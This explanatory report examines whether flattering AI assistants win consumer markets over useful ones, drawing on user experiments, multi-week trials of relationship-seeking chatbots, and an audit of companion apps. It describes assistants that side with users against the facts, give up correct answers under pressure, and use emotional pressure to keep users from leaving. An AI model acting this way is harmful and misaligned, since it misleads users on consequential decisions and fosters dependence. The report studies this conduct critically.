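# Will pleasing AI assistants outcompete useful ones in consumer markets?

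## What the question asks and how to measure an answer

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, writes text and carries out tasks in conversation with a user. The two main kinds offered to the public are general assistants for any purpose, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, which mainly offer conversation with an invented character, friend or partner. Both kinds can win customers by being useful or by being pleasing. An assistant is useful here if people choose it mainly for what they know or have finished afterwards, and pleasing if they choose it mainly for how it makes them feel during the conversation. Often the same answer does both. When it cannot, the company has to favour one, and competition for customers may determine which.

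### Three replies to one request

Suppose a woman tells a general assistant that she is sick of her job and wants to hand in her notice on Friday to start a houseplant subscription service. She asks whether she should. Her savings would last four months. She needs $3,600 a month to live on, and each subscriber would bring in $12 a month after costs. Eleven people, most of them friends, have promised to sign up.

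A flattering reply might read, "What a wonderful idea. You obviously have the drive for this, and life is too short for a job you hate. Trust yourself." A blunt reply might read, "No. You need 300 subscribers in four months and you have eleven. Keep the job." A warm but honest reply might read, "That job has clearly worn you out, and wanting something of your own makes sense. But the business can't support you yet. You need 300 subscribers before your savings run out, and you have eleven. Could you sell the first fifty boxes at weekends before you give notice?"

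The blunt and warm replies use the same arithmetic and give the same advice, but they differ in manner. Sycophancy concerns substance, and means agreeing with, praising or siding with the user more than the facts warrant. The flattering reply contains no plainly false statement, but it is sycophantic because it leaves out the figure she most needs. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for such cases. A response is sycophantic only if the user has voiced a belief, preference or view of herself, the response moves towards it, and the move compromises accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. The warm reply passes because it acknowledges her feelings without compromising any of these. The definition is good, but it is barely tested as an instrument because Li and colleagues have tried it on only 48 examples.

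Agreement that the facts support is not sycophancy either. If 290 people had already paid, "go ahead" would be sound advice. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise as separate behaviours. It counts a case only if the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly, which rules out mistakes due to ignorance. Career advice has no such answer key. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, nonetheless includes nearly the same example, telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". Anthropic's automatic grader checks whether Claude pushes back, holds its position under challenge, keeps praise in proportion and speaks frankly. Holding a position matters because an honest conversation can become sycophantic in the next message,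 for example if the woman replies that all her friends love the idea and the assistant drops its objection.

Relationship-seeking is a separate behaviour, in which a model uses personality, self-disclosure and signs of affection to build a bond with the user. For example, a developer could add "I was terrified too, the first time I started over. Promise you'll tell me how Friday goes?" to any of the three replies without changing the advice. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied this behaviour on its own. They had 2,028 British adults talk every weekday for four weeks to versions of a single model made more or less relationship-seeking. On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding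 ones. The gap in helpfulness was 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. So people can enjoy an assistant more without finding it more helpful, though these ratings measure users' impressions of help, not whether they were better off.

Sycophancy does not always please users either. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) asked 877 people to judge conversations between a chatbot and a user, and found three components in their judgements: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (lavish flattery, eagerness to please) and excitement. Excitement was associated with favourable opinions of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. Some people do like flattery even when they recognise it, as *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits* (Caddy, 2026) reports. Rehani and colleagues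 count excitement as part of sycophancy, whereas under Li and colleagues' rule an enthusiastic answer is harmless unless it misleads. The stricter usage is better for a question about markets because it separates what users enjoy from what harms them.

In practice the two are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote the model's answers in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content, then trained five models on them. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. Training two of the models on cold answers had no comparable effect. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the experiment is a reason to doubt that a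 company can make a model warmer without changing anything else.

### How often the two needs conflict

For most requests, pleasing the user and being useful don't conflict. Someone who wants a bug fixed or a letter translated is pleased by a correct result, and someone who wants a silly poem about a cat is asking to be pleased. The two conflict only when the facts contradict something the user hopes or believes.

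In a sample of a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic found that about 6% sought personal guidance, and 26% of those concerned work and careers. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Multiplying 6% by 9% gives a rough estimate of one conversation in 185. This understates how often pleasing the user conflicted with helping them, because it counts only the times Claude gave way, and it omits other sycophancy, such as praise for weak essays. Even so, the conflict seems to arise in a small share of conversations, though these include decisions about jobs, money and marriages.

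### How users' approval reaches the model

At least one large maker has a written policy that favours the warm but honest reply. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asked for "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, it faulted a cheerful comment on a haiku only because the comment didn't mention that the poem breaks the 5-7-5 pattern. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced an update that reorganised the document around five values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new text at length. In it, OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and says the model should consider how the user might respond to consequences she has overlooked. OpenAI also warns against deciding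 for her, for example about a houseplant business.

A company's methods can reward something different from what it writes down, and two methods matter most. One is preference training, which adjusts a model to produce more of the answers people rate highly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers score them with "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the resulting assistant. If the woman gives the flattering reply a thumbs-up, she does so that day, months before she can know whether the business will survive.

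An A/B test gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares what they do. Before a release, OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of people and looks at thumbs up and down, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Users' approval in the moment can therefore count twice, first in preference training, which changes the model, and again in the A/B test, which helps decide whether the changed model goes out to everyone. This happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

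People who worry that pleasing assistants will win expect assistants to become more flattering gradually, without any company intending it. They argue that users prefer the slightly kinder of two answers, training reinforces that preference, product tests show that people come back more often, and a company that resists loses customers to those that don't. Someone who left a job on bad advice may never trace the result to the assistant, so the company loses no business over the mistake. And a user whose assistant has drafted her contracts and explained her blood test correctly will also trust its opinion of her business plan.

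The case against the idea that pleasing assistants will win starts with what people want an assistant for. Someone who needs a working spreadsheet finds out within minutes whether she has one, and a charming manner doesn't make up for a broken formula. Praise soon loses its value when everybody receives it, and a company that hopes to sell the same model to hospitals and law firms has a reputation to protect. A less comfortable reply is that people who seek kindness from a machine may be getting something worth having. Julia Freeland Fisher of the Clayton Christensen Institute, in an interview for Axios' *AI sycophancy*, said it was "no surprise" that people at constant risk of judgement online want flattery, or at least some psychological safety. On that view, a market that supplies it is meeting a real need.

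### Three possible outcomes

Pleasing assistants could win if companion apps draw people away from general assistants, or if general assistants themselves become more pleasing.

In a split market, useful and pleasing assistants are separate products, usually from separate brands, though one company could own both. Many people would have both on their phones and use them at different times. The general assistant could be frank, since users who want praise could get it elsewhere. Companion apps would keep their own paying customers, and the makers of general assistants would mostly not offer romance or role play.

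The alternative is a combined product, in which people use the same assistant to correct a spreadsheet in the morning and to talk about a bad day in the evening, and separate companion apps stay marginal. If the combined product leans towards usefulness, it is good company but still gives the unwelcome figure of 300 subscribers, and its maker withdraws an update that brings people back more often but makes answers worse. If it leans towards pleasing, successive versions praise users more and object less, and they express affection and invite users to keep talking after the task is done.

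An observer can't distinguish these two combined products by market share, because one app has most of the users in either case. Ordinary tests of ability may not help either. Ibrahim and colleagues trained warmer models that made more mistakes than the originals elsewhere but did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smallest models. An observer would have to ask successive versions questions like the one about the houseplants and compare the replies.

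### Four yardsticks

"Outcompete" also needs a measure. The simplest is the number of users, preferably those active in a given week or month. Companion services have together drawn hundreds of millions of people, according to Kirk and colleagues, but a running total like this can include many who tried an app once and left.

Measuring success by time spent almost automatically favours pleasing assistants. An assistant that answers a question in two minutes serves its user better than one that takes twenty minutes to give the same answer, but it scores a tenth as much. What revenue measures depends on who is paying. A subscriber who needs reports written pays for results, a lonely subscriber pays for company, and an advertiser pays for attention.

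Retention is the share of a group of new users still active, or still paying, after a stated time; churn is the share who leave in a stated period. Retention is some evidence of usefulness, since people presumably return to what serves them, but they also return to AI companions they find pleasing. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI plays down time spent and treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Engagement means how often and how long people use a product, whatever they gain from it, so OpenAI's measure still includes the frequency part of engagement. Retention can also understate usefulness, as when someone finishes a tax return, is entirely satisfied and does not open the app again for a year.

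An invented example shows how the yardsticks can disagree.

| | Companion app | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 2 million | 100 million |
| Average minutes per user per day | 60 | 8 |
| Total minutes per day | 120 million | 800 million |
| Paying users and monthly price | 100,000 at $10 | 4 million at $20 |
| Monthly revenue | $1 million | $80 million |
| New users still active after three months | 20% | 45% |
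| New subscribers still paying after three months | 70% | 65% |

The companion app has far more minutes per user but far fewer users and much less revenue. The general assistant retains a larger share of all new users, while the companion app retains a larger share of paying users. If the general assistant's maker added a little more affection and praise, raising average use from 8 minutes a day to 10, the extra 200 million minutes a day would exceed the companion app's original total, even if the companion app's own figures stayed the same.

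## What people choose when they compare flattering and balanced assistants

A company gains from making its assistant more flattering only if users prefer the result. Three large experiments have tested whether they do by asking people to rate or choose between versions of the same model that differed in how readily they sided with the user. In two of them people favoured the sycophantic version, while in the third they liked it slightly less. Most of this apparent conflict arises because the experiments compared the sycophantic version with different alternatives.

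### Approval and disapproval after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most lifelike, 800 people each recalled a real dispute they had been in, for example over excluding somebody or interfering in somebody else's business, and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two chatbots. Both chatbots were versions of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. One had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint of the same title).

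People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its replies 9% higher in quality, about half a point on a seven-point scale. They trusted it 8 to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had found the writer at fault, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's sycophantic reply or a critical version rewritten to take the forum's side. The sycophantic reply made people 43 to 62% more sure they were right and 21 to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. Of those who read it, 50% apologised or admitted fault when they wrote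 to the other person in the dispute, compared with 75% of those who read the critical reply. A friendlier tone did not change these judgements.

The harm is clearer in the invented dilemmas than in the live chats, because nobody knows who was to blame in the 800 real disputes. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, and some of the gap may come from the critical chatbot pushing people to apologise when they didn't need to.

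Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to make their models less sycophantic, because the trait that causes harm also brings people back. But their experiments didn't observe whether people came back, or have them choose between chatbots. They also compared the sycophantic assistant with one that sided against the user. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the one in the invented dilemmas as "critical of the user but still polite". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The sycophantic chatbot in the live chats endorsed users' behaviour about as often as leading commercial models did, so the experiment in effect compared something like the assistants people already had with one that disapproved of them.

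### A choice of three

In the last of five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 American adults described a personal situation on which they wanted advice. They then had a three-turn chat with each of three assistants, labeled only Models A, B and C. The sycophantic assistant supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and the challenging one questioned the user's views and gave counterarguments. When asked which assistant they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the chats made a detectable difference.

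People who picked the flattering assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who picked another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and those who picked the challenging assistant more often said theirs gave the most objective advice.

An earlier study in the same series had similar results. Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant and rate the support they received. Their ratings suggest that the sycophantic assistant was more pleasing but no more useful. It scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on esteem (recognising the user's strengths) and 0.54 higher on emotional support, but the difference on practical advice and new perspectives was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero.

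In the first study of the series, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how much various kinds of support would matter to them, either from someone close or from an AI system. Those thinking of a person rated emotional support and esteem as far more important than those thinking of an AI system did, while both groups rated practical advice about equally. A company that asked customers in advance what they want from an assistant would therefore probably underestimate how many would pick the pleasing one after trying it.

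The 54.6% may overstate the demand for sycophancy because of how Ibrahim and colleagues built the alternatives. For the neutral assistant, they had the model write an ordinary reply, then used a second pass to remove any validating language. For the challenging one, they added a hidden exchange in which the user had asked the model to point out flaws and contradictions. All three assistants had the same instructions on tone, but the neutral one withheld approval even when the user had earned it, and the challenging one looked for faults whether or not there were any. Participants couldn't choose a warm but honest assistant, which might have satisfied those who mainly wanted to feel understood. The trial also lasted only three turns, although in a separate three-week study by the same team, people kept rating the sycophantic assistant as more understanding.

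### More flattery than usual

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked whether people would like an ordinary assistant better if it flattered them more, which is closer to what a company would want to know. In March 2026 they gave each of 1,510 American adults ten decision tasks from a set of thirty. The tasks included sharing money with a stranger, investing a small sum, forecasting the stock market and working out a tax bill, and most tasks paid participants according to their decisions. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone in about a third of the tasks, and in the rest they spent up to four minutes with a chatbot before deciding.

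The baseline chatbot's instructions were designed to make it talk like ChatGPT and similar products. The more sycophantic chatbot had the same instructions, plus encouragement to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Conlon and Schwardmann used another model to list the arguments each chatbot raised. In baseline chats, 62% of the arguments supported the participant's leaning, so the ordinary assistant was already sycophantic. In the more sycophantic chats, 77% did.

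After each chat, participants rated it from 1 to 5 for usefulness and enjoyment, and said whether they wanted a later conversation with the same chatbot or a different one. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices decided which chatbot they got. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower on usefulness and 0.03 lower on enjoyment. About 65% asked for the same chatbot again, and extra sycophancy reduced that share by 1.5 percentage points.

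These differences are tiny, and the last could be due to chance, since its margin of error runs from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of about 0.1. The results therefore don't establish that extra flattery repels people, but it didn't attract them either. A better model did attract people. Half the chats ran on GPT-5.2 and half on the older GPT-4o. The newer model scored 0.18 points higher on usefulness and 0.12 higher on enjoyment, and requests for the same chatbot were about 5.6 percentage points more common with it.

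Before each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants whether they would rather talk to the AI about that task or a later one. Participants wanted the AI more for complicated tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less for moral ones. They seem to have treated the chatbot mainly as a source of answers.

### A preferred level of sycophancy

Conlon and Schwardmann use the economists' idea of a bliss point, the amount of something that satisfies a person most, to explain why people did not want more flattery. A user might resent an assistant that criticizes every plan, enjoy an encouraging one, and get nothing from one that praises everything she types. Current models may already be close to the bliss point, perhaps because companies have adjusted them to it. If so, a company could lose users by making its assistant much blunter but would not gain any by making it more flattering.

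Their experiment can't establish this by itself, because it had no version less sycophantic than the baseline. Users who wanted less flattery than ChatGPT gives them would have produced much the same results. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested versions both more and less sycophantic than the baseline. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the ordinary model and two were sycophantic to different degrees. They instructed the fourth, which they call objective, to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason.

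People liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, it averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary model on any measure, and participants did not talk longer to either of them. With only about fifty people per version, a small advantage could have gone undetected, but the ratings fit a preference for about as much flattery as the ordinary model gives.

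An assistant with the level of sycophancy users prefer may not be honest. In a separate test without human participants, Naveed and Fain asked each version factual questions while a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. The people in the study did not see this test, so they did not knowingly choose errors. If competition keeps assistants at the level users like best, they may often give up correct answers under pressure.

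The preference might level off because simply making a chatbot more sycophantic adds much more obsequiousness, which puts people off, than excitement, which attracts them. In a study by Rehani and colleagues, people who read strangers' conversations with chatbots were less willing to use a chatbot themselves if it seemed obsequious (a correlation of about -0.2) and more willing if it seemed excited (about 0.3), while uncritical agreement made almost no difference. In one sample, a chatbot told to flatter and agree scored 1.85 standard deviations higher on obsequiousness than one told to challenge the user, but only 0.46 higher on excitement. Agreement may have mattered so little because the readers had no personal stake in the conversations.

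### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What people discussed | Less sycophantic version | More sycophantic version | Which they favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | A real dispute of their own | Disapproved of the user | About as approving as commercial models | The more sycophantic |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice of three | A personal situation | Neutral, or challenging | Supported the user's views | The more sycophantic (54.6%) |
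| Conlon and Schwardmann | Decision tasks, mostly paid | Similar to ChatGPT | More supportive than commercial models | The less sycophantic, by very little |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Objective | Ordinary model | The ordinary model |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy opinions | Ordinary model | Two sycophantic versions | No clear difference |

The studies disagree mostly because they compared sycophantic assistants with different alternatives. People favoured the more sycophantic version whenever the alternative was more critical or reserved than a commercial assistant, but extra sycophancy had no benefit when the alternative was an ordinary assistant. Both results follow if people like assistants more as sycophancy increases, but only up to roughly the level of today's models.

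The size of the difference between the assistants also matters. Cheng and colleagues' two chatbots took opposite sides of a quarrel, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann raised the share of supportive arguments by 15 percentage points, and a smaller change should have a smaller effect. But size can't fully explain the results, because Naveed and Fain's most sycophantic version was very different from the ordinary model and still earned no better ratings.

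Subject matter probably explains some of the rest. Someone asking whether she was wrong to leave a friend off a guest list has her self-image to protect, while someone estimating a tax bill mostly wants the right number and loses money if she gets it wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on choices that involve people's identity. Naveed and Fain's policy questions come closer to such choices, and the extra flattery gained nothing there either, but few people feel as strongly about single-use plastics as about their marriage. None of these experiments let people with a personal problem choose between an ordinary assistant and a more flattering one. Makers of companion apps would most want to see that comparison, and people could well prefer more flattery in that setting.

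Incentives seem to matter least. In principle, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had a reason to answer carefully, because their choice might determine a later conversation, while Cheng and colleagues' participants only said what they thought they would do. But the choice took effect for only about fifteen people, for one short chat each. The ratings of usefulness and enjoyment pointed in the same direction, even though nothing depended on them.

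### The 45.4% who chose otherwise

Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment is the most informative about a split market because it recorded what individuals picked. Of the 500 participants, 273 chose the sycophantic assistant and 227 did not. The paper's test statistic implies that the 227 divided into groups of 125 and 102, so the neutral and challenging assistants each had a substantial following. A company that could release only one of the three would do best with the sycophantic one, since a majority chose it over both others. A competitor with a franker assistant could then go after the other 45%, which on these numbers is a large pool of possible customers.

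Whether people who choose the challenging assistant would become customers depends on how strongly they prefer it, which a first choice does not measure. Someone who finds it slightly better may not install a second app to get it, and the small differences in most of these ratings suggest that many people would not.

Each participant chose once, about one situation, so the 45.4% could reflect lasting differences between people or the situations they were asked about. If some people always want frankness and others always want support, separate brands make sense. But the same person may want comfort after a break-up and criticism of a business plan, and could get both from two apps or one adjustable assistant. The averages in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment don't settle this either, because an overall effect near zero could result from some users wanting more flattery and others wanting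 less.

Personal troubles are also a small part of what people bring to a general assistant. If the 54.6% held for all requests for personal guidance in Anthropic's sample, those requests would lead people to prefer the sycophantic assistant in roughly 3% of conversations. Those few conversations could still determine which assistant someone becomes attached to.

### What users do when they notice

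People often fail to recognise sycophancy, which should help it keep its appeal. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students with little experience of machine learning repaired two faulty prediction programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. One chatbot corrected their misconceptions about the problem and the other went along with them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable one, yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. The study is small, but it weakens the argument that people who use an assistant for work will quickly find out when it misleads them, because most of these students did not suspect the chatbot even though they could see how well their programs were performing. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that participants called the sycophantic chatbot objective or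 fair about as often as the critical one.

Warning people that an assistant is sycophantic reduces its appeal only a little. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict, some of them under a permanent banner saying "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The banner reduced people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.15 standard deviations and slightly lowered their trust. They felt just as well understood as people who saw no banner, and they were no more willing to make amends. A competitor that advertised its rival's flattery might therefore win a few customers, but people would still feel understood by the sycophantic assistant, which is what most said they had chosen it for.

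Some users notice the flattery themselves. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, covering the second half of 2025. Many users noticed it because every answer began with stock phrases of praise. Others tested for it. A start-up founder gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas, and it backed all of them. People also put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or asked it again in different words to see whether the answer changed to suit them.

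These users responded in different ways. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions telling ChatGPT to be more critical, and some users learned to skip the compliments. Others switched to a competitor they found franker, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI and used it only for practical tasks. Only the users who switched clearly help a rival, since those who rewrote their instructions had made their existing assistant franker.

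Some users recognised the flattery and still liked it. Noshin and colleagues classed 9.96% of the discussion as positive about it and 9.46% as negative. These are rough counts based on word lists, and people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are not typical users, but the near tie is striking because complaints are easy to find there. People who defended the praise were often dealing with trauma or low self-esteem, or had few people to talk to. Some said it had helped them recognise that they were being abused, and a few credited it with saving their lives.

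## How the appeal of a pleasing assistant changes over weeks

Most experiments on flattery recorded what people thought after a single conversation or a few short ones. These first impressions are a poor guide to whether people will still be customers months later, which is what a company selling subscriptions needs to know. People can tire of a charming personality, but they can also become attached to something they no longer enjoy.

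### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to return to it. The two usually rise and fall together, but *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence that they can separate. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain regions never ate voluntarily, yet they still licked their lips normally when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food harder without appearing to enjoy it more. In one study of people, cocaine users kept pressing a button for a dose too low to feel, while insisting that they were getting a placebo. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more reactive in susceptible people, so that craving grows even if pleasure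 declines.

Retention measures whether people come back to an app, so it depends on their wanting to use it. It includes people who open the app every night without much pleasure and leaves out those who enjoyed it but never think of it again. A pleasing assistant could therefore become much less enjoyable and still keep its users.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk and colleagues ran their four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots to see whether liking a chatbot and wanting it diverge over time. They randomly gave each participant one of five versions, from cold and formal to openly affectionate, for weekday chats of five to ten minutes. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a survey a month later.

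All five versions were the same model, Llama-3.1-70B. While it produces text, a model like this represents the conversation as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained a further list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one friendly and one detached. Adding the vector to the activations at one layer of the model made friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it made detached replies more likely. To set the strength, they multiplied the vector by a number before adding it:

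new activations = original activations + strength × steering vector

The five steering strengths were −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Steering took more work than instructing the model to be friendly, but users can persuade a chatbot to ignore an instruction. When simulated users asked for a change of manner, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

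In the first session, people rated the two relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the two relationship-avoiding ones. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions then fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. At those rates, the lead had shrunk to about 4 points by the twentieth session.

If both trends continued, the remaining 4.2-point lead would disappear after about 12 more sessions, early in the seventh week. That date is unreliable because the statistical model assumes straight lines. People often get used to something quickly at first and more slowly later, so a small lead could persist. After a year of weekdays, the same lines would put the colder versions 82 points ahead on a 100-point scale, which is hard to believe. The lead is also an average over moderate and strong versions, whose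 leads may fade at different rates. The trial does show that first-session ratings overstated the advantage at the end of the month nearly threefold.

Neither kind of version had a lead in helpfulness, and that did not change detectably over the month.

Engagement and attachment both peaked at an affection strength of about +0.5, and people liked the most affectionate version less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The median model released in 2025 scored the equivalent of +0.28, so ordinary assistants are already fairly close to the peak. On these results, a companion app can't beat a moderately warm general assistant just by being more affectionate. But the sample came from the general public, and people who seek out companion apps may like more affection.

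Signs of attachment grew while enjoyment faded. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it to measure wanting. It averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose over the month for everyone, but faster with those versions, and mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The relationship-seeking versions also left people 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

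The most concrete sign of attachment came at the end of the study, when Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either finish or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot. Forty-four per cent stayed. The odds of staying were twice as high as after a single session, though the researchers had not assigned people to the two trials at random. On average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the colder ones, so some of the goodbyes may be politeness or habit.

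Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell. Both rose in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more, and 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of "dependency formation". One additional person showed this last pattern for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking version rather than policy with a colder one. "Dependency" is a strong word for the pattern, because the sorting ignored the size of the changes and would include someone who enjoyed the chats slightly less and felt a little sadder when they ended.

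### Three weeks of agreement

An assistant can also please by agreeing with the user, and this may keep its appeal longer than affection does. In the longest of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from 16 personal topics in which the user was doing or considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

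People felt more understood by the sycophantic assistant than by the neutral one from the start. This feeling grew with both assistants, but faster with the sycophantic one, even though it kept no memory between conversations. Other ratings taken after each session, including people's mood and how certain they felt, stayed level or declined slightly, so the sycophantic assistant didn't become more enjoyable.

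People who used the sycophantic assistant also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral assistant. They were a little less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. If friends come to seem slightly less understanding by comparison, users have a reason to return to the assistant that doesn't depend on its novelty. However, the effect is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had classed the satisfaction measure as exploratory.

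### Can both results be right?

The two trials disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Kirk and colleagues found that engagingness faded, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no growth in enjoyment either. But the trials do conflict on whether people felt understood. Kirk and colleagues asked people every week whether they felt connected to the chatbot and understood by it. Those ratings fell by an average of 1.7 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

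The most likely reason is that the studies tested different behaviour. Jokes and declarations of affection probably lose their appeal with repetition, whereas agreement applies to whatever new problem the user brings. One weakness of this explanation is that the steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as more affectionate. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a range slightly wider than the one used in the trial. People with the relationship-seeking versions were therefore probably getting more agreement too, but the appeal still faded.

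Kirk and colleagues' participants may have had less use for approval than Ibrahim and colleagues' did. Ibrahim and colleagues picked topics on which approval would be especially welcome, while half of Kirk and colleagues' participants debated policy with a chatbot that always argued for the proposal. But personal topics alone don't preserve an assistant's appeal. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, personal conversations were 2.6 points more engaging than political ones at first, but lost that advantage over the month. The choice of model could also matter, since Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o, which may have been better at finding something new to say. Separating these explanations would require a trial that varied affection and agreement independently in one model.

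In both trials, people warmed to a less pleasing assistant over the weeks. The relationship-avoiding versions became more engaging, and the neutral assistant made people feel more understood. A company that releases a more reserved assistant may therefore get worse ratings in the first week than after a month, if users stay that long.

### When users try to leave

Companion apps rely on more than being enjoyable. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. For each app, the researchers ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional pressure to prolong the conversation.

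| App | Farewells that drew a manipulative reply |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies, so an app can offer companionship without this behaviour. The audit can't show that the other companies planned it. For example, users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and some of those characters may be playing a clingy role.

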